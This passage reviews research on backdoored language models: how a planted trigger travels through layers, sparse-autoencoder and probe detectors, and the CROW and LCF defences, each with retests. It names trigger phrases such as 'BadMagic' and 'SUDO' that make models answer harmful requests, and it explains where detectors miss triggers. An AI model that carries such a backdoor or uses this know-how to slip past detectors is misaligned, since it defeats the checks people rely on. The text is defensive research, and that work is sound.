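u(l, x) = μ(l) + d(l, x)

A per-layer baseline removes μ(l), the component that all prompts share. This includes the large values at the first token, the strong turn in the first layer and the general growth of states near the last layer. A spike at the same layer on every prompt is a general feature of the model, so it isn't evidence of a trigger.

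The remainder d(l, x) reflects task, meaning, language and unusual words, as well as any trigger. The standardised distance divides it by its usual spread, which reduces false alarms but can also hide a trigger's effect. Suppose a coordinate of the update averages 0 for general instructions and 4 for programming questions, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A detector calibrated only on instructions gives a typical programming question a score of 4 in this coordinate. If half the calibration prompts are programming questions, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 2.24, so the score drops to 0.9. But an ordinary instruction that a trigger shifts from 0 to 4 now also scores 0.9.

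Separate baselines for the two groups would catch this trigger if the detector assigns the prompt to the right group. Finer groups need more calibration prompts, and there is no complete list of harmless tasks to draw them from. Some phenomena also contribute to both parts of the equation. For example, a baseline can capture the layer at which attention sinks appear, but their strength on a particular prompt remains in d(l, x).

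### Designs that alter the residual stream

Some of the shared jumps depend on design choices. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one component at a time. The standard version reached a maximum value of 3,818. Adding normalisation after each sublayer reduced this to 520, and applying input normalisation only to the attention queries and keys reduced it to 92. Neither change worsened perplexity. When linear layers replaced the usual MLPs, large values still appeared, but they built up over several layers.

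Gated attention, which scales attention outputs by a factor computed from the current state, nearly eliminated the spikes. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) similarly found no clear compression valley in models with gated attention.

In models with several parallel streams, such as DeepSeek-V4, measuring the sum of the streams can separate the layer's output from the mixing. For example, if two streams hold (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the mixing step replaces each with 80% of itself plus 20% of the other, they become (8, 2) and (2, 8). Each stream moves a distance of about 2.8 even if the layer adds nothing, but their sum is still (10, 10). When the mixing preserves the sum, any change in the sum comes only from the layer's output. However, the sum doesn't show information moving between streams, which can matter because later layers may give the streams different weights.

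A further option is to let each layer attend over the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their plain sum. If o(j) is the output of layer j and o(0) the embedding, the input to layer l is

x(l) = Σ w(j, l)·o(j)

summed over all j below l, with weights w that can depend on the prompt. The difference between one layer's input and the next is then

x(l+1) − x(l) = w(l, l+1)·o(l) + Σ [w(j, l+1) − w(j, l)]·o(j)

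Only the first term comes from the latest layer, and the rest comes from reweighting older outputs. Suppose two older outputs are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and their weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The input then moves from (9, 1) to (1, 9), a distance of 11.3, even if the latest layer's output has a weight of zero. For such a model it makes more sense to measure o(l) and the weights separately, since a trigger could act through either.

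## What a planted trigger changes inside a model

Whether changes between layers can reveal a trigger depends on how the trigger's effect travels through the model. Researchers have traced this in most detail for the trigger that switches Gaperon-8B from English to French. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

### Isolating the trigger's effect

Adding a phrase to a prompt changes the states in any model, and training on poisoned data can change them even for prompts without the phrase. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) separates these effects by running a clean and a poisoned model on the same input, with and without the trigger. Each run gives a margin g, the score of the attacker's target answer minus the score of the original one. The total shift has three parts:

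g(poisoned, trigger) − g(clean, no trigger) = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction

The trigger effect is the shift the trigger phrase causes in the clean model, and the weight effect is the shift poisoning causes without the phrase. Suppose the clean model's margin is −5 without the phrase and −4 with it, while the poisoned model's margins are −4.5 and +3. The total shift, from −5 to +3, is 8. The phrase alone adds 1 and poisoning alone adds 0.5, so the remaining 6.5 occurs only when the two are combined.

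Comparing only two of the four runs can mislead. A 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found unusual attention in the later layers. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) object that such a comparison mixes the trigger's circuit with other changes that poisoning made to the model. In the example, the two models differ by 7 on the triggered input, and 0.5 of that difference is the weight effect.

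Kulumba and colleagues instead compare different inputs to the same model. Their main control puts the trigger's nine tokens in random order, which keeps the same tokens but breaks up the phrase. The model preferred French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% with the scrambled one.

To find the components responsible, they used activation patching. They first ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its internal activations. Next they replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, which usually restored the preference for English. Finally they repeated this corrupted run with one saved activation put back. If D is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, then

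recovery = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D triggered − D corrupted)

D was typically 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after corruption. A component that raises D from −0.9 to 3.1 therefore has a recovery of 4.0 / 6.4, or about 62%.

### From Latin words to French output

The trigger comes at the end of each test prompt, so the model predicts the next word from the trigger's last token. Attention has to bring information about the other eight tokens to that position. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the state there one layer at a time, recovery followed an S-shaped curve that rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. They conclude that heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble the trigger at the last position. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. With scrambled tokens, all 128 heads they examined had effects near zero.

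The heads seem to join the fragments into words and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% in four of the five other orders, and 70% with the word order completely reversed. Early layers also normally assemble words from fragments, a process called detokenization. Layers 3 to 7 lie 9 to 22% of the way through the model, within the range that Busigin and Pinter found for this process. A harmless but rare Latin phrase would probably require some of the same processing.

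The depth at which assembly starts is less certain than it appears from the curve. Random noise disrupted the model so much that six of ten sampled outputs were degenerate text, such as repeated characters or pieces of code. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with common English words instead of noise. This raised recovery at layer 3 from 1% to 47%, but the two methods agreed within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31.

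Once assembled, the signal stays at the last position through the middle layers. No MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 restored any of the French preference. Kulumba and colleagues attribute their negative recoveries, between −5 and −20%, to inserting one triggered output into an otherwise corrupted run. Attention in layer 17 was an exception, with an average recovery of 22%. Its role remains unclear because its effect varied widely between prompts and disabling it did not reliably stop the switch.

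The signal still matters at these depths. Replacing the last position's state with its corrupted version, at any single layer, removed nearly all of the French preference. In the late layers this result is almost inevitable, because the next token is computed from that state and the replacement also removes everything else the state contained. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions from layer 28 onwards was more informative. It had little effect, so by then the last position held nearly everything needed for the switch.

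Language probes mostly missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues trained one at each layer to distinguish French from English sentences. The probes correctly classified natural French at every layer, but classified triggered prompts as English through much of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26. The last-layer probe classified triggered prompts as French with near certainty.

Kulumba and colleagues infer from this that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the natural difference between the two languages, but a further check weakens that claim. For 30 sentence pairs, they subtracted the state for the English sentence from the state for its French translation. The differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is most hidden, the natural French direction is poorly defined, so the signal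 has no stable axis to be orthogonal to. They therefore treat patching as their main evidence. The probe results show only that these language probes miss the signal.

The MLP in layer 31 turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Its recovery was about 62%, nearly three times that of attention in layer 17. These percentages can't be read as shares of a whole, because the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30 would then together contribute −130% or less. The test also favours the last MLP, because no later layer can distort its output, whereas the output of an early head passes through many layers that still work with corrupted information. We therefore can't conclude that the last MLP is twenty times as important as the strongest early head.

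### How the switch would appear in layer updates

The residual stream can carry a signal through layers that do not update it. Suppose layers 3 to 7 together add a trigger signal of length 5, and the middle layers after them neither change it nor respond to it. The triggered and clean states differ by 5 units at every middle layer, but each middle layer adds the same update to both. Comparing the two states at any one of these layers would reveal the trigger signal, but a detector that subtracts adjacent layers' states would miss it there.

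Real middle layers probably respond to the trigger to some extent. Kulumba and colleagues measured effects on the output, not the size of the updates, so their results do not show that the middle layers' updates are normal. The results do suggest that the trigger's contribution is concentrated in the early layers and the final layer, where a sharp change is weak evidence of a trigger. In the early layers, many heads each contribute a little while the model also assembles ordinary words. The final layer, where the effect on the output is most visible, also changes the prediction sharply on harmless text.

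### Ordinary language heads

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the trigger works through its own attention heads or through heads that the model already uses for language. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, each with one trigger for French and another for German. For each real trigger, they made ten fake Latin triggers that matched it word for word in token count. They then took each head's average output under the real trigger, inserted it into a run with a fake trigger, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of a continuation in the target language.

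A second ranking, made without any trigger, compares contexts in the target language with English ones. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the ten highest-ranked heads in each ranking by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. Five shared heads would give 5 / 15 = 0.33. Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Random sets would give less than 0.01.

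Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms between 7.5 and 25% of the way through the model, across all three sizes. In the 8B model, the heads with the clearest overlap for French were later, in layers 27 and 30. These findings fit the idea that the model assembles the trigger early and uses its ordinary language components late.

The ablation results support reuse less consistently. Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both after the trigger and in natural German text. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models, which saw a lot of French in training. The overlap shows that the trigger engages many of the same heads, but not that the switch to French depends on them.

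Lasnier and colleagues argue that a backdoor built from normal components could escape detectors that look for abnormal activations. Such detectors might still catch it, because an ordinary French head can be unusually active for an English prompt. But a harmless translation request could activate the same head.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling its behaviour

A component can respond reliably to a trigger without causing the behaviour that follows. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested the difference with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features, chosen from a large learned set:

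state ≈ b + Σ h(j)·d(j)

Here d(j) is the direction of feature j, h(j) is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a fixed vector. Most values of h(j) are zero. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and the MLPs.

To find features that detect the trigger, they compared English prompts ending in a trigger with ordinary translation requests and with random training text. The translation requests matter because a feature for French output would respond to them too. Each feature received an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

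F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tested control in two ways. Removing features from triggered prompts shows whether the language switch needs them, while adding a feature's direction to normal English prompts shows whether it can cause the switch. The best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders trained on text that contained extra triggers, were:

| Source of features | Best F1, either trigger | French output after adding a feature | Fall in French after removing features | Fall in German after removing features |
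|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

The entries in a row can come from different autoencoders. All three sources produced near-perfect detectors, but only features from the residual stream gave useful control. Part of this gap is expected, because removing what one sublayer adds can leave the signal from earlier layers intact.

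Within the residual stream, too, features that detected the trigger well did not always come with features that controlled the output language. One autoencoder had a feature that detected the trigger with an F1 of 0.999, and adding one of its features produced French in 89% of normal prompts. A larger autoencoder at the same layer detected the trigger almost as well (F1 of 0.998), but adding its features produced French in at most 4%. In the smaller autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, so a feature can detect a trigger without specifying which language should follow.

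At layer 26, autoencoders trained on text without triggers had no feature with an F1 above 17% for French. Removing selected features from the residual stream still lowered the rate of French output from 75% to 39%. The researchers needed triggered prompts to select these features, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not use the same procedure.

Suppressing the behaviour was often easier than causing it. Removing features could reduce the rate of switching to German from 92% to zero, but adding a feature at layer 15 never produced German with the autoencoders in the table. German made up less than 1% of the training text, so adding a single direction may not be enough to make the model write it.

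In the residual stream after layer 31, the best feature for the French trigger activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from such prompts, giving an F1 of 0.32. Removing it and the other two candidates did not suppress French output, which rose from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language choice the model has already made. A detector based on them would mostly recognise French output.

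These interventions are limited because the autoencoder's approximation of a state can lose the trigger before the researchers remove any feature. At layer 15, the approximations from several autoencoders reduced language switching to zero on their own. Antoun and colleagues kept a removal test only if the model still switched language at least half the time with only the approximation in place.

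Barez and colleagues describe another successful detector, this one for "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave only after a trigger. The detector, a linear probe, identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. They caution that a probe shows what information a state contains, not whether the model uses it.

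*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looked for signs of a trigger in how a model's features interact. The model has 33 million parameters and repeatedly prints a hostile phrase after a trigger word. The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, whose training text contained no triggered examples. The features still interacted more strongly on the trigger and on some of the output tokens than on typical tokens. The test did not show that these interactions control the behaviour.

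### Control in Llama and Qwen

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, tested control in two other models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by planting three backdoors. One made the model label world news as sport after a trigger sentence. Another made it refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024", and the third made it answer harmful requests containing the word "SUDO". To rank attention heads, the researchers inserted each head's average output on triggered prompts into a clean prompt and measured how much the probability of the planted answer rose.

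They then removed the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, and measured the attack success rate:

| Backdoor | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong news label | 100% → 9.7% | 91.9% → 30.7% |
| Fixed refusal | 100% → 69.5% | 100% → 90.6% |
| Harmful answers | 75.8% → 3.5% | 78.9% → 54.3% |

The abstract reports a reduction of over 90%, as does the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version listed for the ICML conference. Only two of the six combinations, both in Llama, reached that figure. In the other four, the backdoor either depended on more heads than these or could work without them.

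Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the 32 heads to form a "backdoor vector". In Llama, adding it to the last token's state at layer 5 raised the success rate of the harmful-answer backdoor from zero to 85% on prompts without the trigger. Subtracting it at layer 16 from triggered prompts lowered the rate from 76% to 0.4%. The vector had almost no effect after layer 27. This resembles the Gaperon result, in which features from the middle of the residual stream, but not the last layer, controlled the switch. In Qwen, however, subtracting the vector lowered the success rate of the same backdoor only from 79% to 56%.

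A replication on LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, shows that some of this control was superficial. It repeated the fixed-refusal experiment, where the attack success rate counts only one exact sentence. With 32 heads removed, Llama's attack success rate fell to about 65%, but the model still refused around 99% of triggered requests. Many answers began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

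The backdoor vector did better, but it too was less effective than the original measure suggested. At each model's best layer, it restored 46% of the good answers Llama would normally give and 28% of Qwen's, compared with apparent success rates of 95% and 75% on the original measure. Changing the measure also moved Llama's best layer from 20 to 11. An intervention may change the planted sentence without restoring normal processing.

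### Other triggers and other depths

Triggered and clean prompts often produce distinguishable states in early layers. Yu and colleagues trained probes on the last token's state, which separated triggered prompts from clean ones with 90 to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. From layer 3, a probe trained at one layer also worked almost perfectly at neighbouring layers, and after layer 17 the probes worked across most of the remaining layers. This suggests that the format of the states changes gradually and then stays fairly stable.

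These results are consistent with the failure of the language probes in Gaperon, because Yu and colleagues trained their probes on triggered examples, while Kulumba and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary French and English. But the clean prompts had no trigger-like phrase, so the early probes may have learned to recognise the added words. Fake triggers, such as those Lasnier and colleagues used, provide a stricter comparison.

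The components that produce the triggered behavior vary more. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that early-layer MLPs mattered most in models based on GPT-2 that switched to toxic language. They first examined a three-layer model with a vocabulary of positive, negative and neutral words. After its first layer, the states for prompts with the trigger word already formed a separate cluster. Replacing any one MLP's output with its average on untriggered inputs stopped the switch to negative words.

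The difference from Gaperon may come partly from the task. The small model's test inputs had two words, with the one-word trigger last. The trigger was therefore already at the position that made the prediction, so the MLPs could respond to it without attention first copying it from another position. The early attention heads and dominant last MLP in Gaperon may be specific to that model and its nine-token phrase.

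A model can also respond to only part of the planted trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained Llama 2 7B to answer harmful requests containing "BadMagic". The full trigger worked on 70% of test requests, but "Magic" alone worked on 36% and the fragment "agic" on 52%. The comparison has no success rate for requests without a trigger, so the model may have answered some of these requests because it refuses less in general. Moving another trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", from the beginning to the end of requests cut its success rate from 66% to 18%, although Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger's position matters little.

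They also compared the model's states at four layers for three groups of prompts: benign requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. At layer 1, the two harmful groups were similar to each other and clearly different from the benign group. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved closer to the benign ones, and at layer 31 they were more similar to benign requests than to harmful requests without a trigger.

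This trigger can make a harmful request appear more normal on a detector that measures distance from harmless states at a single layer. The path from one group to the other may still contain an unusual update, but without measurements between layers 1 and 11, we cannot tell whether the states moved in one jump or in ten steps of similar size. The backdoored model is about to answer these requests as it would answer benign ones, so their states should be similar even if the trigger does nothing to disguise them.

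All these triggers are fixed words, phrases or sentences. Jin, Li and colleagues note in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that trigger design has moved towards dynamic and implicit triggers. A model might detect such a trigger only after it has processed the meaning of the text, so triggered and clean processing could separate later than they do in Gaperon.

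Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use ordinary circuits as the language switch does. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a backdoored model keeps its normal means of refusing. The experiment used harmful requests that backdoored Gemma and Qwen models had answered. Adding a direction associated with refusal at the middle layer raised the refusal rate from 1.6% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 0.8% to 38.3% in Qwen, compared with at most 9.4% for control directions. A harmful trigger could therefore work by keeping the model's ordinary refusal mechanism inactive, but the experiment does not show how.

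## Defences that look for jumps between layers

Two defences assume that a trigger makes the state change abruptly from one layer to the next. CROW, which Min and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, retrains a model so that its states change more smoothly. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), which several of the same researchers published in April 2026, blocks prompts whose layer updates look unusual, without changing the model. Neither method requires knowledge of the trigger.

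### How CROW retrains a model

Min and colleagues motivate CROW by comparing clean and backdoored models on both clean and triggered text. They report that the backdoored models' states are unstable from layer to layer when the trigger is present, while clean models show smooth transitions.

Like the four-run comparison of output scores described earlier, this design separates the combined effect of the trigger phrase and the altered weights from the effect of each alone.

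*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* found that for three backdoors in Gemma-2-9B, the combination of trigger and altered weights accounted for 87 to 97% of the shift towards the attacker's answer. A working backdoor should produce this result, which is compatible with either a jump at one layer or a gradual drift over many.

To make a model smoother, CROW uses a loss based on the cosine similarity of adjacent states:

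smoothness loss = average over layers of [1 − cos(h(l), h(l+1))]

A layer that leaves the direction of the state unchanged contributes 0, and one that turns it by a right angle contributes 1. Since the defender has no triggered text, CROW disturbs clean text instead. It computes how the smoothness loss changes with each coordinate of the token embeddings e, then moves every coordinate a fixed distance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

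e′ = e + ε·sign(gradient of the smoothness loss)

This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to find a small disturbance with a large effect. If an embedding is (0.3, −0.2), the gradient is (0.04, −0.001) and ε is 0.1, the disturbed embedding is (0.4, −0.3). Both coordinates move by 0.1, although the loss is much more sensitive to the first.

The model then processes the disturbed embeddings, and training adjusts its weights to lower

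total loss = next-token loss + α·smoothness loss on e′

where α sets the importance of smoothness. The next-token loss keeps the model useful. Without it, training could reach a perfect smoothness score by making every layer merely rescale the state. The direction of the final state would then be that of the last token's embedding, so the model would ignore the rest of the text.

CROW needs only 100 clean examples and takes minutes on a single GPU. Min and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, CodeLlama and Mistral 7B, with backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, caused refusals or inserted code. They report large reductions in attack success with little loss of general ability. In a plain-language summary for the conference, they make the stronger claim that, after CROW, a wide range of poisoned models behave as if nobody had planted the trigger and remain as helpful as before on everyday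 tasks.

### Does smoothness prevent amplification?

Min and colleagues attribute the effect to the loss, which makes every layer almost isometric and so prevents the amplification that triggers depend on. An isometric layer preserves distances. If a trigger moves the embedding by 0.01 and every layer is isometric, the triggered and clean states are still 0.01 apart at the end, which is probably too little to change the output.

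The smoothness loss constrains angles, so the theory needs a further assumption to draw conclusions about distances. It assumes that the lengths of the states stay within a narrow band. The reason is clear from an identity for the length of the layer update:

‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖² = (‖h(l+1)‖ − ‖h(l)‖)² + 2‖h(l)‖·‖h(l+1)‖·(1 − cos)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states. If both states have length 100 and their cosine is 0.995, the update has length 10. If both have length 800, the same cosine gives an update of length 80. Since cosine does not depend on length, a layer can also double the length of the state without raising the smoothness loss.

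In real models, state lengths grow with depth, and the first token's state can become extremely long, as it does in Llama 2 7B, one of the models used to test CROW. This violates the theory's assumption that lengths stay in a narrow band. The assumption could perhaps be weakened, because each sublayer normalises its input and so responds mainly to direction. A version of the theory for normalised states would not need similar lengths.

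Even then, the loss could miss amplification, because it compares a prompt's state at one layer with the same prompt's state at the next, whereas amplification concerns the distance between two prompts' states. Suppose a clean prompt's state is (100, 0) at every layer, a trigger changes the starting state to (100, 0.01), and each of ten layers doubles the second coordinate. The triggered state ends at (100, 10.24), so the layers have amplified the trigger's effect 1,024 times. The clean prompt's smoothness loss is zero throughout, and the triggered prompt's loss peaks at 0.0013, at the tenth layer. A turn of 26 degrees, which Liu and colleagues found typical of the middle layers of Pythia-410m, contributes 0.10, nearly 80 times as much.

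Disturbing the embeddings during training helps somewhat, because training then penalises the model for amplifying those particular disturbances. But they are chosen to raise the smoothness loss fastest, so they may not resemble the trigger and may instead exaggerate a sharp change that the model needs for ordinary text. CROW could still remove backdoors in practice, though not necessarily by making layers near-isometric.

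### Retests of CROW

Min and colleagues retested CROW as a baseline for LCF. They planted backdoors with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of changing all the existing ones. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, tested CROW on a different problem, LoRA add-ons that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Both groups also tried ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, without the smoothness loss. The table gives mean attack success rates.

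| Retest | Model | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 97.5% | 19.3% | 16.2% |
| Min and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| Min and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Huo and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 74.6% |
| Huo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| Huo and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

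CROW substantially lowered attack success in only two of the six rows, and in one of these, ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well. In the other, Qwen2.5-7B, CROW was 25 points better than fine-tuning, but some of that difference may come from additional training. Min and colleagues trained CROW for five passes through the examples on that model and the fine-tuned version for only two. On Llama-3, they trained CROW for one pass and the fine-tuned version for two.

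The improvement on Qwen was also very uneven. By my calculation, using only the published success rates, the average success rate fell to 50% for backdoors that made the model insult the user but stayed at 98% for those that made it refuse. On Llama-3, the refusal backdoors were easier to remove, with a remaining success rate of 10%, compared with 23% for the insult backdoors.

Min and colleagues say CROW failed on Qwen because LoRA stores the backdoor in a small set of directions at right angles to those that clean training changes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they used the same LoRA method to plant the backdoors in Llama-3, where CROW removed most of them.

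CROW also left 24.2% of Llama-3's answers to clean prompts incoherent, meaning almost empty, highly repetitive or made up largely of symbols. Incoherence lowers the attack success rate too, since a model that writes gibberish does not produce the planted answer. In an extreme case, pruning, which sets the smallest LoRA weights to zero, cut attack success on Llama-3 to 2.5% but made 78% of clean answers incoherent. Incoherence probably accounts for only part of CROW's reduction in attack success. If 24.2% of triggered answers had become incoherent and nothing else had changed, attack success would have fallen from 97.5% to about 74%, but it fell to 16.2%.

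It is also unclear which loss this retest used. CROW's smoothness loss compares adjacent layers of one model, but in an appendix, Min and colleagues describe it as penalising differences between the intermediate states of the fine-tuned and original models. The original model here is the backdoored one, so the loss in the appendix would be zero if training changed nothing, and it would tend to preserve the backdoor. Three of CROW's four authors ran the retest, so a loosely worded description is more likely than a wrong loss, but the two papers do not settle the question.

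The results of Huo and colleagues, who include CROW co-author Yige Li, do not depend on that appendix. In their tests, accuracy on GSM8K, the task the add-ons were meant for, fell by only 0.2 to 3 percentage points. The main weakness is that the comparison does not show how often the models complied with harmful requests that lacked a trigger. If the add-ons had weakened refusals in general, part of the remaining 72 to 79% would not be due to the backdoor.

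CROW did better in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, but only against dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their answers. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired answer. For example, to make a model label news as sport, the attacker would put the trigger into sports stories. On Llama-3.1-8B, CROW reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 15.6%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time.

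This fits the Llama-3 result above, where the poisoned examples also had altered answers. It fits less well with the Gemma-2 result, where CROW removed almost none of the backdoors of the same type. The outcome evidently depends on the model, the planted behaviour and details of training, as well as the type of attack.

### Does removing a backdoor show that jumps caused it?

Even if CROW had worked every time, its success would not show that abrupt changes cause the planted behaviour. Retraining changes many weights at once, and smoother transitions are only one of the results. It may also have changed the weights that detect the trigger or those that produce the planted answer. In the Llama-3 retest, training without any smoothness loss removed nearly as much of the backdoor as training with it.

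Better evidence would require measuring the layer-to-layer updates on triggered text before and after training. If the planted behaviour disappeared while these updates stayed just as abrupt, then abruptness was not enough to cause it. If the updates became smooth and the behaviour persisted, abruptness was not necessary. A useful control would be a second copy trained with α set to zero and everything else the same, including the number of passes and the disturbed embeddings.

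Activation patching could test, without retraining, whether a jump between layers causes a model's behaviour, but it has to separate the size of an update from its content. Suppose one layer moves the state six units towards French. Removing this update may restore English simply because it removes the information that the answer should be French. A more informative experiment would spread the same six units over twelve layers. If the model still answered in French, that would suggest the behaviour depends on the update's content rather than its abruptness.

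*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* offers an explanation of CROW's results that does not involve jumps. CROW may work best when a backdoor is largely separate from the rest of the model. The paper used sparse autoencoders to find the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. For dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when the trigger and the poisoned weights were both present. For clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 were, and more of the features also took part in normal processing. This is only a correlation between two types of attack, and the feature counts come from Gemma-2 while CROW's success rates come from Llama-3.1.

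CROW's failures don't rule out a role for jumps either, because CROW trains the model only on clean text and may leave the transitions between layers as abrupt as before on triggered text.

### How LCF scores a prompt

LCF relies on triggered prompts producing unusual updates and does not require knowing what causes the behaviour. It runs once, while the model processes the prompt and before any text is generated, and uses the last token's state at every layer.

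The score for a single layer, s(l), is the standardised distance described earlier, with 200 clean prompts as the baseline. Since typical values of s(l) differ between layers, LCF standardises them again:

z(l) = [s(l) − mean of s(l)] / standard deviation of s(l)

where the mean and standard deviation also come from the 200 clean prompts. A value of 2 means that the layer's score is two standard deviations above normal.

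The next step combines the layers into one number. Simply adding the scores would ignore the fact that some layers tend to rise and fall together. LCF therefore uses

D = √(zᵀ·P·z)

where z lists the scores of all layers and P is the inverse of their covariance matrix, which records how much each layer's score varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose two layers have a correlation of 0.9 on clean prompts. If both score 2, D is about 2.1, because they often rise together. If one scores 2 and the other −2, D is about 8.9, because this almost never happens on clean prompts.

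Estimating the covariance from only 200 prompts is difficult. A model with 48 layers has 1,176 distinct variances and covariances. Some combinations of layers will hardly vary in the sample by chance, and the inverse would then treat a small departure in them as extremely unusual. LCF reduces this problem with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance C with a simpler matrix:

shrunken covariance = (1 − k)·C + k·v·I

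Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and k is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the data. In the simpler matrix, all layers have the same variance and are uncorrelated. This matrix gets more weight when the measured covariance is noisier.

Min and colleagues say that this combination gives a high score to a signal spread over several correlated layers, even if no single layer stands out, but this is true only if the signal departs from the usual correlations. If 32 layers each score 1 and their scores are uncorrelated on clean prompts, together they contribute 32 to D². If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, they contribute only 1.1. A trigger that raises all the scores together, as a slightly unusual clean prompt might, could therefore go undetected.

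LCF tests for unusual updates, whether or not they are abrupt, so a high D does not always mean that the state jumped. If one coordinate of an update is normally 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 0 is ten standard deviations from normal. The layer has changed that coordinate less than usual, but its score rises as much as if it had added 10. D can also rise when a layer's update is closer to the average than usual, because a strongly negative z(l) also counts as a departure.

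To set the threshold, LCF leaves out one clean prompt at a time, recalculates the covariance from the other 199 and scores the prompt it left out. It then chooses the threshold that 10% of these scores exceed. A new prompt that scores above the threshold gets a fixed refusal message, and answers to all other prompts pass through unchanged. The calculation slows the model by less than 0.1%.

### Results on 56 backdoors

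Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 combinations of four models, seven kinds of trigger and two planted behaviours. The behaviours were answering "You are stupid!" and refusing. Three triggers were a fixed word or phrase: "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". One combined several words, and another used a word chosen at random. The last two rewrote the whole prompt, one with an unusual sentence structure and the other in an archaic style.

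The table shows the share of triggered prompts that LCF missed, with and without two combinations. Min and colleagues excluded these two because the models often showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts too.

| Model | Unflagged, after exclusions | Unflagged, all 14 combinations | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
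| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

In 49 of the 54 remaining combinations, LCF missed at most 5% of triggered prompts. The highest miss rate was 30%, for the refusal backdoor with a combined trigger in Llama-3. These rates are much lower than CROW's on the same backdoors. However, LCF blocks about 15% of harmless prompts, while CROW changes the model and can make its answers incoherent.

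The false-positive rate was above the 10% target on all four models, which Min and colleagues attribute to the small number of calibration prompts. The procedure for setting the threshold may also contribute. When it leaves a prompt out, it recalculates only the covariance, so the mean and spread of each coordinate still include that prompt. This makes the prompt look slightly more normal than a new prompt would.

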